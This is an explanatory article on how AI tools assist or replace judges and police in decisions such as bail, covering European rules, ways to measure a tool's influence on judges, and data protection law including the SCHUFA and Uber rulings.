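# Assisting or Replacing the Decision-Maker: AI in Court and Police Decisions

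## Where AI enters the decisions of courts and police

Courts and police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to transcribe recorded speech, search case files, summarise documents, draft reports and orders, match faces against photographs and estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. Nearly every rule on the subject allows AI to assist the decision-maker but forbids it to replace them. In assistive use, AI contributes to a decision that a person still makes based on their own assessment of the case. In substitutive use, the AI output settles the decision, either because no person takes part or because the person who does adds nothing.

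The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) keeps a public register of court technology. It is part of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. According to CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), the register holds 176 tools, 51 of them added in 2025. Thirty-three of those 51 offer "decision support", meaning they ease or automate some stage of reaching a decision. CEPEJ had received no report of a fully automated decision process without human supervision, though the register depends on what member states and users send in, so it could miss one. If AI output is settling cases in European courts today, a judge or clerk is probably still nominally in charge.

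### The steps of a decision

A bail ruling, a charging decision and a civil judgment differ in law, but people have to do roughly the same seven things in each.

| Step | What it involves | Tools that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting material | Interviews, camera footage, records | Transcription, translation, face recognition |
| Organising it | Sorting, indexing and condensing the file | Search, redaction, summaries |
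| Finding facts | Settling what happened and whom to believe | Software that lists where witness statements agree |
| Applying the law | Setting the facts against the legal test | Legal research, lists of points still to prove |
| Choosing an outcome | Release or detention, charge or no charge, an amount of money | Risk scores, sentencing and compensation calculators |
| Giving reasons | Writing the judgment, order or report | Drafting software |
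| Carrying it out | Notifying people, supervising them, publishing the ruling | Anonymisation, risk tools for prison and probation |

This order is simplified. After reading the legal test, a judge may go back and ask for more evidence, and in a short hearing several steps happen in the same few minutes.

*Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025) sorts the tools into analysis, synthesis and generation, according to what they do with their input. Analysis tools classify, match or convert existing material. They include transcription and face recognition, which can compare one face with a watchlist of faces. Synthesis tools combine data to predict or profile. They include risk scores, which are numbers or categories that estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as reoffend or miss a court date. Generation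 tools produce new content from an instruction. They use large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue a passage with likely words. These models can summarise a file, suggest interview questions or write a witness statement, but they sometimes produce fluent statements with no basis in the material, called hallucinations.

Taka and colleagues found 58 tools in use, on trial or under experiment in England and Wales. Many serve more than one stage of the criminal process:

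- community policing and offender management: 44
- intelligence: 37
- investigation: 43
- charging: 2
- trial or guilty plea: 1
- sentencing: 0
- prison and parole: 6
- probation: 6

Taka and colleagues suggest that the drop may reflect greater caution as a case nears the point of decision. That is plausible, but their map is incomplete because some forces declined to be interviewed. It also records where people operate a tool, which can be far from the stage where its output is used. For example, a judge passing sentence may have a probation report that includes a risk assessment, and the tools they found at the probation stage mainly predict risk. A score could therefore reach the judge even in a system with no AI tools at sentencing.

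Language models are the fastest-growing kind of AI in court and police decisions. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) identifies 15 police tasks that these models could take on within five years, many of which are already being trialled. The tasks range from answering officers' questions about policy to writing the police report that a prosecutor reads before deciding on a charge. For the courts, CEPEJ surveyed its member states in October 2025 and published the results in its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025). Of 33 respondents, 46% confirmed that their courts use generative AI, most often to summarise documents and help with editing. None mentioned using it to quantify the likely outcome of a case.

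### A bail case

A hypothetical case shows how these tools work together. It combines police tools like those being tested in England and Wales with a risk score like those American courts use at bail hearings, where a judge decides whether an accused person waits for trial at home or in jail.

A woman tells an officer that her former partner came to her flat and pushed past her at the door. The officer records the interview. Transcription software drops a word, so "pushed past me" becomes "pushed me". A camera in the stairwell has recorded a man's face, and face recognition software returns the former partner's custody photograph as a possible match. A language model then rewrites the transcript as a chronological witness statement, which repeats the transcription error. Another model summarises the case file. A prosecutor reads the summary and charges the former partner with assault. Before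 the hearing, a risk tool computes a score from his age, his criminal record and the charge.

Five tools have now been used on the case, and no judge has seen it. The judge will get a statement, a summary and a score that all depend on the same dropped word, though they appear to support one another. The statement repeats the error, the summary repeats the statement, and the score is higher because the charge is more serious than it should be.

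The woman might catch the mistake when she checks her statement. But Calder and colleagues point out that spotting an omission or an invention in a generated statement depends partly on the memory of the people who were in the interview. They give a real example from ADA, a tool that police in Hertfordshire tried out for writing witness statements. One generated statement included the words "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", although nobody had described her during the interview. Even a corrected error can do damage later, because in England and Wales the police should list the faulty draft among the unused material, and the defence can then use it to argue that the witness first told a different story.

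The judge must still decide what to believe about the incident and the man's circumstances, apply the legal test for detention, choose between release, conditions and jail, and explain the choice. Software could draft that explanation too. CEPEJ's guidelines favor full human judicial intervention wherever someone may lose their liberty, with generative AI limited to technical support in such cases. The guidelines do not cover a conventional risk score, which generates no text.

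### Predicting, drafting and deciding

A risk score and a bail decision address different questions, though both involve a prediction about the defendant. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, compares the two predictions in simple notation. X stands for the recorded facts about a defendant, such as age, charges and criminal history. The machine uses only those facts, so its prediction is f(X). The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U stands for relevant things missing from the data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε stands for noise, such as the judge's tiredness or uninformative aspects of the defendant's manner. Both functions estimate the same outcome, such as whether the person will be arrested again.

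The decision, D, is an act, such as releasing a person or setting an amount of bail. Even a perfect forecast would not determine D, because the judge may also weigh aims that are not part of any forecast, such as deterrence or retribution.

The gap is clearest when a tool's supplier or a court turns a probability into a label. Suppose a tool gives each of 100 defendants a 35% chance of reoffending, and the estimate is right on average. If the court releases them all, about 35 will reoffend. If it calls them "high risk" and detains them all, it locks up about 65 people who would have committed no offence. Whether 35% should count as high depends on how bad each of those results is, which data can't settle. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore treat the choice of threshold as normative. Whoever sets the cut-off, perhaps years earlier and in another city, has made part of the value judgment before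 the bail judge opens the file.

Similarly, a draft order has no legal force until a judge adopts it. The judge is the formal decision-maker, the person the law designates to decide, and only the judge's decision obliges a jail to hold or release someone.

An AI tool can have more influence over a decision than its formal role suggests. If a judge releases everyone the tool marks as low risk and detains everyone it marks as high risk, without looking further, its output settles every case. That use is substitutive, even though the tool formally only predicts and the judge signs each order. If another judge treats the same tool's score as one fact among several, the use is assistive. The software's design may encourage one use or the other, but doesn't alone determine which occurs.

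### Where the distinction comes from

In 2017 an interviewer asked John Roberts, the Chief Justice of the United States, whether he could foresee smart machines assisting with fact-finding in court or even with judicial decisions. Roberts answered that the day had already come. The Australian legal scholar Tania Sourdin repeats the exchange in an article that gave the debate much of its vocabulary. Sourdin (2018), in *Judge v Robot?*, distinguishes three levels of court technology:

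- Supportive technology informs and advises people who use the justice system, for example through websites that explain legal options.
- Replacement technology takes over activities that people used to carry out, or carry out in person. A video hearing in place of a physical one is an example.
- Disruptive technology changes how judges work and can produce very different forms of justice, particularly where software predicts outcomes.

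Sourdin locates the difficulties for the judge's role in the replacement and disruptive levels. Her levels measure how far technology alters the process, which is a separate question from who or what decides the case. A bail hearing by video link is replacement technology in her sense because it replaces the courtroom, but it is not substitutive use because the judge still decides. Outcome prediction is disruptive in her scheme whether a judge weighs the forecast or simply obeys it.

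European institutions took up that second question. In December 2018 CEPEJ adopted its *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2018), the first European instrument on the subject. The charter's five principles concern fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency, and "user control". Under user control, justice professionals should be able to review the decisions and data behind a result, and should not necessarily be bound by it in the particular case. In a short presentation note, CEPEJ (2018) applied this principle to judges, who should remain free to depart from the tool's output.

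CEPEJ's charter is less strict than its reputation suggests, because it leaves room for tools that resolve disputes. When CEPEJ wrote it, judges in member states did not seem to be using predictive software day to day. The charter requires that people be told whether a tool's solution is binding, which suggests that some solutions can be. People must also be told of any AI processing of their case and be able to object, so that a court hears the case directly. The charter is therefore compatible with a machine handling a case first, as long as the person can still bring it before a judge.

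Two years later, the governments of the EU member states took a stricter position. The conclusions that the Council adopted on 13 October 2020 welcomed AI that assists judges and speeds up proceedings, as Wahl reported in *Council Conclusions on Digitalisation in Relation to Access of Justice* (2020). But the Council of the European Union's *Access to Justice* (2020) also states, "A court decision must always be made by a human being", and adds that the decision cannot be delegated to an AI tool. The Council listed tasks that AI might come to perform, including transcription, translation, anonymising case law, analysing legal documents and estimating a lawsuit's chances of success. Estimating who will win is very close to deciding who should win, which is the judge's task. The Council gave no test for when a judge who has read such an estimate is still the one deciding.

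Later European texts keep the distinction between assisting and replacing the decision-maker. In *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making*, Strikaitė-Latušinskaja (2025) traces it from the 2018 charter to the EU's AI Act of 2024 and calls the two models "supportive" and "substitutive". Her substitutive model is the robot judge, a system that conducts proceedings and issues binding decisions with little or no human involvement. This is the clearest case of replacement, and European policy plainly excludes it. A judge who signs whatever the score implies is harder to classify, because final authority still rests with a human, as the supportive model requires.

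### What depends on the answer

Responsibility for errors should depend partly on whether AI assists or replaces the decision-maker. In its 2025 guidelines, CEPEJ holds judges solely responsible for their decisions whatever technology they use, and wants the state to pay for damage that generative AI causes in the justice system. This allocation is sensible if the judge assessed the case, but if the tool decided it, the judge is held responsible for a mistake they had no realistic chance of noticing.

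Police can find it hard even to trace an error. Some of the intelligence behind a 2025 decision to ban supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match was wrong, including an item about a match against West Ham. Calder and colleagues quote a letter in which the West Midlands Chief Constable later explained that the item came from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, and not from a Google search, as the force had previously believed.

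On appeal, a higher court can examine a judge's findings and reasons, but it may have little to examine when the result came from a model whose workings nobody can reconstruct. The Council of the European Union warned in 2020 that such opacity could undermine a person's ability to challenge the decision, and with it the right to a fair trial. Some protection applies even when a human clearly made the decision. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, as Strikaitė-Latušinskaja describes it, calls for remedies that include the ability to contest decisions "substantially informed" by AI.

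The legal duties also vary with the use. Data protection law has special rules for solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement that have legal or similarly serious effects. The AI Act also regulates assistance, even when a judge makes the final decision. It classes tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law as high-risk, and allows them only under duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Those duties were due to start in mid-2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027, according to CEPEJ's 2026 report.

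## What it means for a person, not a tool, to make the decision

When the Council of the European Union insisted in 2020 that a human being make every court decision, it gave no way to check whether one had. There are at least five things a checker could look at:

- formal authority: whom the law names as deciding
- the step: which part of the decision the tool performs
- influence: how much the output changes the result
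- reasons: whether the person can explain the result from their own assessment of the case
- freedom to depart: whether the person is able and willing to reach a different result

Three invented judges show that these do not always occur together. Judge Adams signs every order her drafting software produces, without reading it. Judge Brown reads carefully and writes his own judgments, but a search tool chooses which 40 of the 600 documents in the file he sees. Judge Clark decides each bail case on her own, then opens the risk tool's recommendation and finds that it matches her decision.

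### Formal authority

Formal authority is the easiest of the five to check, because a signature usually shows who has it. Courts also need it, since an appeal court has to know whose decision it is reviewing. But Adams, Brown and Clark all have formal authority, so checking for it detects substitution only when no person takes part.

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) describe the gap using two kinds of responsibility. Role responsibility is the set of duties assigned to a person, and causal responsibility is what the person actually contributes to the outcome. Their main example is a weapon that picks out targets and leaves a soldier to approve or abort each attack, but the distinction also fits Adams, who has all of the role responsibility and almost none of the causal responsibility. If a draft sends the wrong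 man to jail, she will answer for it. Douer and Meyer use an existing term, "moral crumple zones", for people who carry the blame when a system fails.

### The step the tool performs

Engineers have long graded automation by how much a machine does alone. A 1978 scale by Sheridan and Verplank had ten levels, from human control to computer autonomy. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) also divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. Within one system, each function can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

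In a court, transcription software acquires information, a risk score analyses it, a recommendation to detain someone selects an action, and a program that notifies the jail implements it. At the selection stage, software might list the possible outcomes, recommend one, carry one out unless the judge objects, or carry one out without asking. A judge, unlike an autopilot, owes people an explanation, but giving reasons has no obvious place among these four functions.

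This criterion is attractive because a court can apply it before buying a tool, using only a description of the product. The court could allow tools that acquire and organise information and refuse those that select outcomes. Brown's search tool would pass easily, but if it leaves out the one witness statement that clears the defendant, Brown can't weigh it. The level of automation also matters, since a tool that ranks all 600 documents and keeps them within reach leaves more to his judgment than one that shows him 40. Clark's tool would fail because it recommends an outcome, even though it has changed none of her decisions.

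Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human factors researcher Kaber, agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They are discussing engineering, but the worry seems to apply to courts too. A product description shows what a judge could do with a tool, but a judge with forty hearings in a morning may not use it that way.

Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so that more of one doesn't have to mean less of the other, and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. An example would be drafting software that wrote a whole order, linked each sentence to its source and let the judge change any of it. That software would get the same grade under the step criterion as the software Adams uses.

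### How much the output changes the result

Let R be the tool's recommendation, E the rest of the case and D the decision. E includes whatever the tool can't take into account, such as what the defendant says at the hearing. Use of the tool is substitutive in effect when, given R, E makes no difference to D, so that D(r, e) = D(r, e′) for every recommendation r and any two versions e and e′ of the rest of the case. For example, if the recommendation stayed the same, replacing a weak alibi with a strong one wouldn't change the decision. Adams's use of the tool fits this definition, but Clark's doesn't, because Clark would have decided differently on different evidence.

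This condition concerns what would happen if the evidence changed, which a record of past decisions can't establish alone. The usual measures are the agreement rate (the share of cases where the decision D matches the recommendation R) and the override rate (the share where it doesn't). Both can mislead, because a judge and a tool may agree only because they respond to the same facts.

Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, show how easily this could happen. They studied more than 22,000 bail cases decided by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, and tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about factors such as age and pending cases. They first set aside the decisions that no good tree could explain, which were 2% to 33% of a magistrate's cases. On the rest, the trees matched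 75% to 100% of decisions, and at least 85% for 17 of the 21 magistrates. A tool built from such a tree would match the magistrate's decisions most of the time even if the magistrate never looked at it.

A better measure compares decisions made with and without the recommendation:

influence = agreement rate when the judge sees R − agreement rate when R stays hidden

In an invented example, two courts use the same risk tool, and each handles 1,000 cases with the score visible and 1,000 similar cases with it hidden.

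| | North court | South court |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions matching the tool, score visible | 950 | 950 |
| Decisions matching the tool, score hidden | 940 | 700 |
| Influence | 1 percentage point | 25 percentage points |

An inspector couldn't tell the two courts apart by their override rates, because both override the tool in 5% of cases. But North's judges would have reached nearly the same results without the score, while in South it produced a net 250 extra matches with the tool per 1,000 cases. With samples this size, the standard error of the difference is about 1 percentage point in North and 1.6 in South, so the score's influence in North is indistinguishable from zero.

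Douer and Meyer's formula is the published measure closest to this test. They measure the human share of a decision as H(D|R) / H(D), where H is Shannon entropy (a measure of uncertainty), D is the decision and R is the machine's output. The ratio is the fraction of the uncertainty about the decision that remains once the output is known. It is 0 if the output determines the decision and 1 if the two are unrelated.

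If half of the recommendations are for release and the mismatches are split evenly between the two kinds of recommendation, the ratio is 0.29 in both courts when the score is visible. Under the formula, the human gets credit only for what can't be predicted from the machine's output, so Clark would get a low share for agreeing with a tool she hadn't consulted. A judge who overrode the tool by tossing a coin would get some credit for the random result. Applying the formula to the cases where the score is hidden as well would distinguish the courts, since the ratio in those cases is 0.33 in North and 0.88 in South.

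### Withholding the recommendation at random

To measure how software recommendations influence judges in a working court, researchers have the software compute and store a recommendation for every case, then randomly choose which ones the judge sees. Because the choice is random, the two groups of cases should be alike on average except in whether the judge saw the recommendation.

To measure a tool's influence, researchers should compare each judge's decisions with and without it. Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases and found that a single magistrate gave them the same outcome 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. Researchers who compare a judge who has the tool with one who doesn't could easily mistake a difference in temperament for the tool's influence.

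Researchers have run this test on real defendants in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first report on the trial, describes it as, to its authors' knowledge, the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, which scores people on their age and criminal history. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail, which the person must deposit to be released, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

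Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. Judges' decisions matched the AI recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they couldn't see it and 75.5% when they could. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), and most of the agreement would have occurred without it.

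The share of people given cash bail barely changed when the judge saw the tool's recommendations, going from 25.2% to 25.6%. This total hides two opposite shifts in the published counts that nearly cancel out. Where the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52% after seeing it. Where the tool recommended a signature bond, cash bail fell from 15% to 11%.

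The influence measure can hide shifts in the same way, because it is the share of decisions that the recommendation pulls into agreement minus the share that it pushes out. A judge who thinks the tool is too harsh on young people might become more lenient with them on seeing a "high risk" label. In North, a net change of 10 decisions in 1,000 could mean that the score changed only those 10, all towards the tool, or that it pulled 60 into agreement and pushed 50 out, changing 110. By the same arithmetic, the score in Dane County could have changed anywhere from about 6% of decisions to about half of them. The upper figure is very unlikely, but the averages don't exclude it.

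Splitting the results by type of case would reveal some of this movement. Researchers could also have the judge record a provisional decision before seeing the score, then count the changes in each direction. In one laboratory study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, participants changed their prediction in 7% of cases when they saw algorithmic advice. But people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just written down, so this method could understate the influence of a score that normally appears at the top of the file.

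Random withholding can also miss influence in other ways. After a year with a tool, a judge may have learned to assess cases the way the tool does, even when the score is hidden. The judge's decisions then match the hidden scores more often, which makes the tool's influence look smaller even as it grows. The test also covers only the tool that is switched off. In the bail case described earlier, hiding the risk score would leave the transcription error in the witness statement and the summary. The test doesn't work for Brown's search tool, because the tool recommends no outcome to compare with his decisions. Testing that tool would require randomly giving judges either its selection or the full file and comparing the results.

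### Planting errors

A low influence score doesn't prove that anyone assessed the case. Suppose Adams, deciding alone, would reach the same result as the software in 99 cases out of 100. Her influence score is 1 point, as in North. But once a draft is on her desk, nothing else in the file affects her decision. The score correctly shows that the tool has changed few results, but it can't show that she has stopped checking, which will matter in the one case where she would have disagreed with the software.

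A tester can check whether the rest of the case still makes a difference to a judge by giving the judge a recommendation that the file plainly contradicts, such as detention because of a conviction that belongs to somebody else with the same name. If it does, the judge should notice the error and depart from the recommendation, whereas Adams, to whom the rest of the case makes no difference, will sign it.

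The tester also needs to know how often the judge rejects sound recommendations. In another invented example, one judge rejects 18 of 20 planted errors and 10 of 200 sound recommendations, and so is telling them apart. A second judge rejects 10 of the 20 errors and 100 of the 200 sound recommendations, which is no better than guessing, even though the high override rate makes this judge look independent.

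*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on how people respond to incorrect AI outputs. A human in the loop is a person who must review an AI output before it takes effect. Participants judged defendants accused of various crimes and received support from a supposed AI system either before or after making their own judgment. Incorrect support affected their decisions. This is some evidence of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available evidence points against it. However, the experiments were simulations, and professional judges might do better or worse with real cases.

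No court could allow someone to be jailed because of a planted error, so testers would have to use closed cases or training exercises, or reveal the error before the order took effect. Judges who know some outputs are wrong will probably check more carefully than usual. That spoils the measurement, but it could be a good reason to keep planting errors.

The Harris County study suggests the kinds of errors a real tool would make. Manchanda and colleagues read the hearing records for a sample of the decisions that no simple decision tree could explain. Every one involved a data-entry or form error, charges outside the county, or a detail the judge mentioned that was missing from the dataset. A tool working from the same data would get such cases wrong even if no tester planted errors in its output.

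### Reasons of one's own

Adams's orders contain full reasons, all written by software, so reasons in a judgment are weak evidence of who made the decision. A more useful check is whether the judge could defend the result without the draft, by explaining which evidence she relied on, why she rejected the other side's best point, and what would have changed her mind. Adams couldn't do this. Clark and Brown could, though Brown's excellent reasons would cover only 40 documents.

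People's explanations of their own decisions are also unreliable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research in which judges claimed to set bail by weighing the charges, criminal history, employment and local ties, but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. US federal courts apply tests with as many as thirteen factors to decide whether a trademark confuses consumers, but two of them seem to determine the outcome. A judge swayed by a risk score could therefore sincerely attribute the decision to the defendant's missed court dates.

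The bail finding suggests that substitution predates computers. If a judge follows the prosecutor's recommendation whatever else is in the file, that recommendation determines the outcome, just as an algorithm's might.

It is still worth requiring judges to give reasons, because the losing side can challenge them and an appeal court can check whether they support the result, even if neither can find out what first led the judge to that result.

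### Able and willing to depart

This criterion is close to what data protection law calls meaningful human involvement, which is review by someone with the authority, information, time and willingness to reach a different result. A person can lack any one of these. Adams has the authority to reject a draft but doesn't want to read it. Brown is willing to correct his search tool but doesn't know what it left out. Another judge might have the whole file but only four minutes to read it, or might fear bad press if someone the tool had marked as high risk committed a crime after release.

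Formal permission to override a system is therefore not enough. Douer and Meyer point out that a person may have authority over a system that is too opaque to supervise. Even someone with good control may have little effect on the outcomes because of chance factors in the machine or its surroundings.

If someone never overrides her tool, her record doesn't show whether she was free to. Clark and Adams both have override rates of zero, Clark because her tool has always agreed with her and Adams because she doesn't read her tool's drafts. Setting a minimum rate would only push Clark to reject recommendations she thinks are right, while Adams could meet it by rejecting every twentieth draft unread.

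Departing often from a system's advice can also be a mistake. In Douer and Meyer's *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), participants sorted ambiguous items into two categories with the help of systems of varying quality. When the system was far better than the person, the person contributed little, even in a major formal role. A small contribution is appropriate for accuracy in such cases, since a weak judge of the items should usually follow a strong one. But participants with poor ability and a superior system still relied on it too little, and so contributed more than they should have.

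It's much less clear when a court should want this kind of deference. The experimental task had right answers, whereas a bail decision also involves a judgment about how much risk to accept.

### Where the criteria conflict

The table gives the answer each criterion suggests to the question of who decided.

| Criterion | Adams signs drafts unread | Brown sees selected documents | Clark decides first |
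|---|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | Judge | Judge | Judge |
| Step | Tool | Judge | Tool |
| Influence | Tool, if she would often have decided otherwise | Depends on what the tool left out | Judge |
| Reasons | Tool | Judge | Judge |
| Freedom to depart | Tool | Doubtful | Judge |

Formal authority conflicts with nearly everything else in Adams's case. The step criterion seems too lenient for Brown's tool and too strict for Clark's, because it is based on a tool's function rather than how the tool is used.

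A tool can strongly influence judges who remain free to depart from it, or barely influence a judge who isn't. South's 25 points would be less alarming than they look if its judges had read every file and changed their minds because the score pointed them to something they had missed. They would then be using the tool well and would catch a planted error, while Adams, with her 1 point, would not.

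The condition that the rest of the case must still affect the decision comes closest to the meaning of assistive use, and planted errors test it most directly. But it doesn't establish who must answer for a decision, and a court can't use it to choose among products that nobody has used yet. A judge might also meet it while reasoning badly or acting on prejudice, since a decision based on the defendant's accent depends on something besides the recommendation.

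Randomly withholding a score in some cases can show, for example, that it changed 25 in every 100 decisions, but not which 25. A defendant who wants to challenge one bail decision needs evidence about that decision: the judge's reasons, the information the judge had, and perhaps a computer log showing that the file was open for eleven seconds.

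## When a human signature is not enough in law

European data protection law restricts solely automated decisions, and a decision can count as solely automated even if a person signed it. A defendant who learns that the judge had the file open for eleven seconds may be able to use that as evidence in arguing that the restriction applies.

### One rule for civil courts, another for criminal justice

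The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs most handling of personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects for them. Automated processing includes profiling, which uses personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that lays down safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

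Criminal justice has its own rule, Article 11 of the EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive. It requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. Consent alone doesn't lift the ban, which makes sense because someone held in a police cell can't freely refuse.

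The rule that applies depends on the purpose of the decision as well as the institution making it. The UK column gives the equivalents that Parliament enacted in 2025.

| Who decides, and about what | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Civil court, about a debt | Article 22 GDPR | Articles 22A–22D, UK GDPR |
| Criminal court, about bail | Article 11, through national law | Sections 50A–50D, Data Protection Act 2018 |
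| Police, about a suspect | Article 11, through national law | Sections 50A–50D, Data Protection Act 2018 |
| Police, about a job applicant | Article 22 GDPR | Articles 22A–22D, UK GDPR |

Either EU rule is hard to enforce against a judge because ordinary data protection authorities have no power over courts acting in their judicial capacity. This limit is meant to protect judicial independence. A defendant who suspects that software decided their bail would normally have to raise it on appeal, or with a supervisory body inside the judiciary if the country has one.

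Both rules also depend on the word "solely". If any human involvement exempted a decision, a court could avoid the rules by paying someone to click "confirm". *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, from the barristers' chambers Cloisters, describes the word as a long-standing concern.

### The score that was already a decision

The leading case, *OQ v Land Hessen*, is about a loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided it in December 2023. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

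SCHUFA supplies lenders with scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. It assigns the person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

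The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU took the three conditions of Article 22 in turn:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the CJEU read it broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
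2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling, so this was met. What a bank employee did afterwards didn't matter here, because the CJEU was now treating the calculation as the decision.
3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the Wiesbaden court, a bank that received an insufficient score refused the loan in almost all cases.

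The CJEU concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

The CJEU's main reason was that the opposite answer would leave a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA's work would be mere preparation, and it would owe OQ no explanation under the rules on automated decisions. The bank might owe her one, but generally wouldn't have the information needed to give it. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, so SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions.

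If a company calculated risk scores for a court and the judges detained almost everyone above the company's cut-off, the same reasoning would make the calculation itself a decision. It would be unlawful without legal authorisation and safeguards, even if judges signed every order and the score was described as preparatory. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the Hamburg data protection commissioner drew a similar lesson on the day of the judgment, noting that AI systems, like credit agencies, often do preparatory work for somebody else's decision.

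The reasoning in SCHUFA probably extends to courts and police, because Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive is worded similarly to the GDPR provision, but the CJEU didn't decide that. The case concerned the GDPR and a contract, and the court stressed that three parties were involved. A police force that runs its own tool has the information a suspect would want, so the gap in legal protection is smaller, and the dispute is again about what the officer contributed.

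In SCHUFA, the CJEU did not say how much reliance on a score counts as drawing "strongly" on it. "Almost all cases" is a demanding standard. In the Dane County trial, the judge imposed cash bail in only 52% of the cases where the tool recommended it, far below the level in SCHUFA. The Wiesbaden finding also concerned only people with insufficient scores, and a court assessing a risk tool should likewise look separately at the defendants it rates high-risk. A judge who follows the score in detaining all of them could still have a respectable overall override rate because of careful decisions about low-risk defendants.

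Like any agreement rate, the refusal rate also doesn't show how many decisions the score changed, since the bank might have refused some of those loans without it. This hardly matters for a lender who knows little else about the applicant, but it matters more for a judge, who has a whole file to consider.

### What the reviewer has to contribute

SCHUFA left open what a person must do for their involvement to count. The EU's data protection regulators had addressed this in their guidelines on automated decisions, adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies computer-generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result doesn't qualify.

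Judge Adams, who signs drafts unread, would fail the test. Judge Brown's case is less clear, because he reads carefully but sees only the 40 documents his search tool selects, which may not include all the relevant data. Article 22 might not apply to his tool at all, since the tool recommends no result and arguably decides nothing about anyone.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied these ideas in April 2023, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. It argued that a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed, finding that Uber hadn't shown that its staff's role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not established the reviewers' qualifications, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating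 their accounts. The court also ordered Ola to explain its use of automated fraud scores and earnings profiles.

The rulings don't bind courts outside the Netherlands, but they show what a sceptical judge might ask a police force. The force would need records of what the officer confirming each result looked at, what the officer knew about the tool, and whether the suspect had any chance to answer. A procedure that only requires an officer to confirm each result would not be enough.

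The people affected need records too. In *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, Turki (2026) recalls that the drivers used the GDPR's right of access to their data, and discusses a reform that could weaken that right. The European Commission proposed the reform, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025. It would also have rewritten Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be framed as a prohibition with limited exceptions.

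Member states have resisted that part, and a compromise text of May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the right not to be subject to such decisions. But it would let organisations refuse access requests, or charge for them, if they can show that the requester intends abuse, such as deliberately burdening public authorities or harming a judicial procedure. A defendant who asks how police software scored them might first have to contest a claim of abuse.

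White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council settled its negotiating position in October 2026, but talks can start only after the European Parliament agrees on its own. For now, Article 22 still applies as the CJEU has interpreted it. The May text postpones any matching changes to the Law Enforcement Directive.

### The United Kingdom's new test

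The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated when no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the result. The Act puts into statute the requirement for meaningful involvement, which EU regulators had only inferred from the word "solely" in Article 22.

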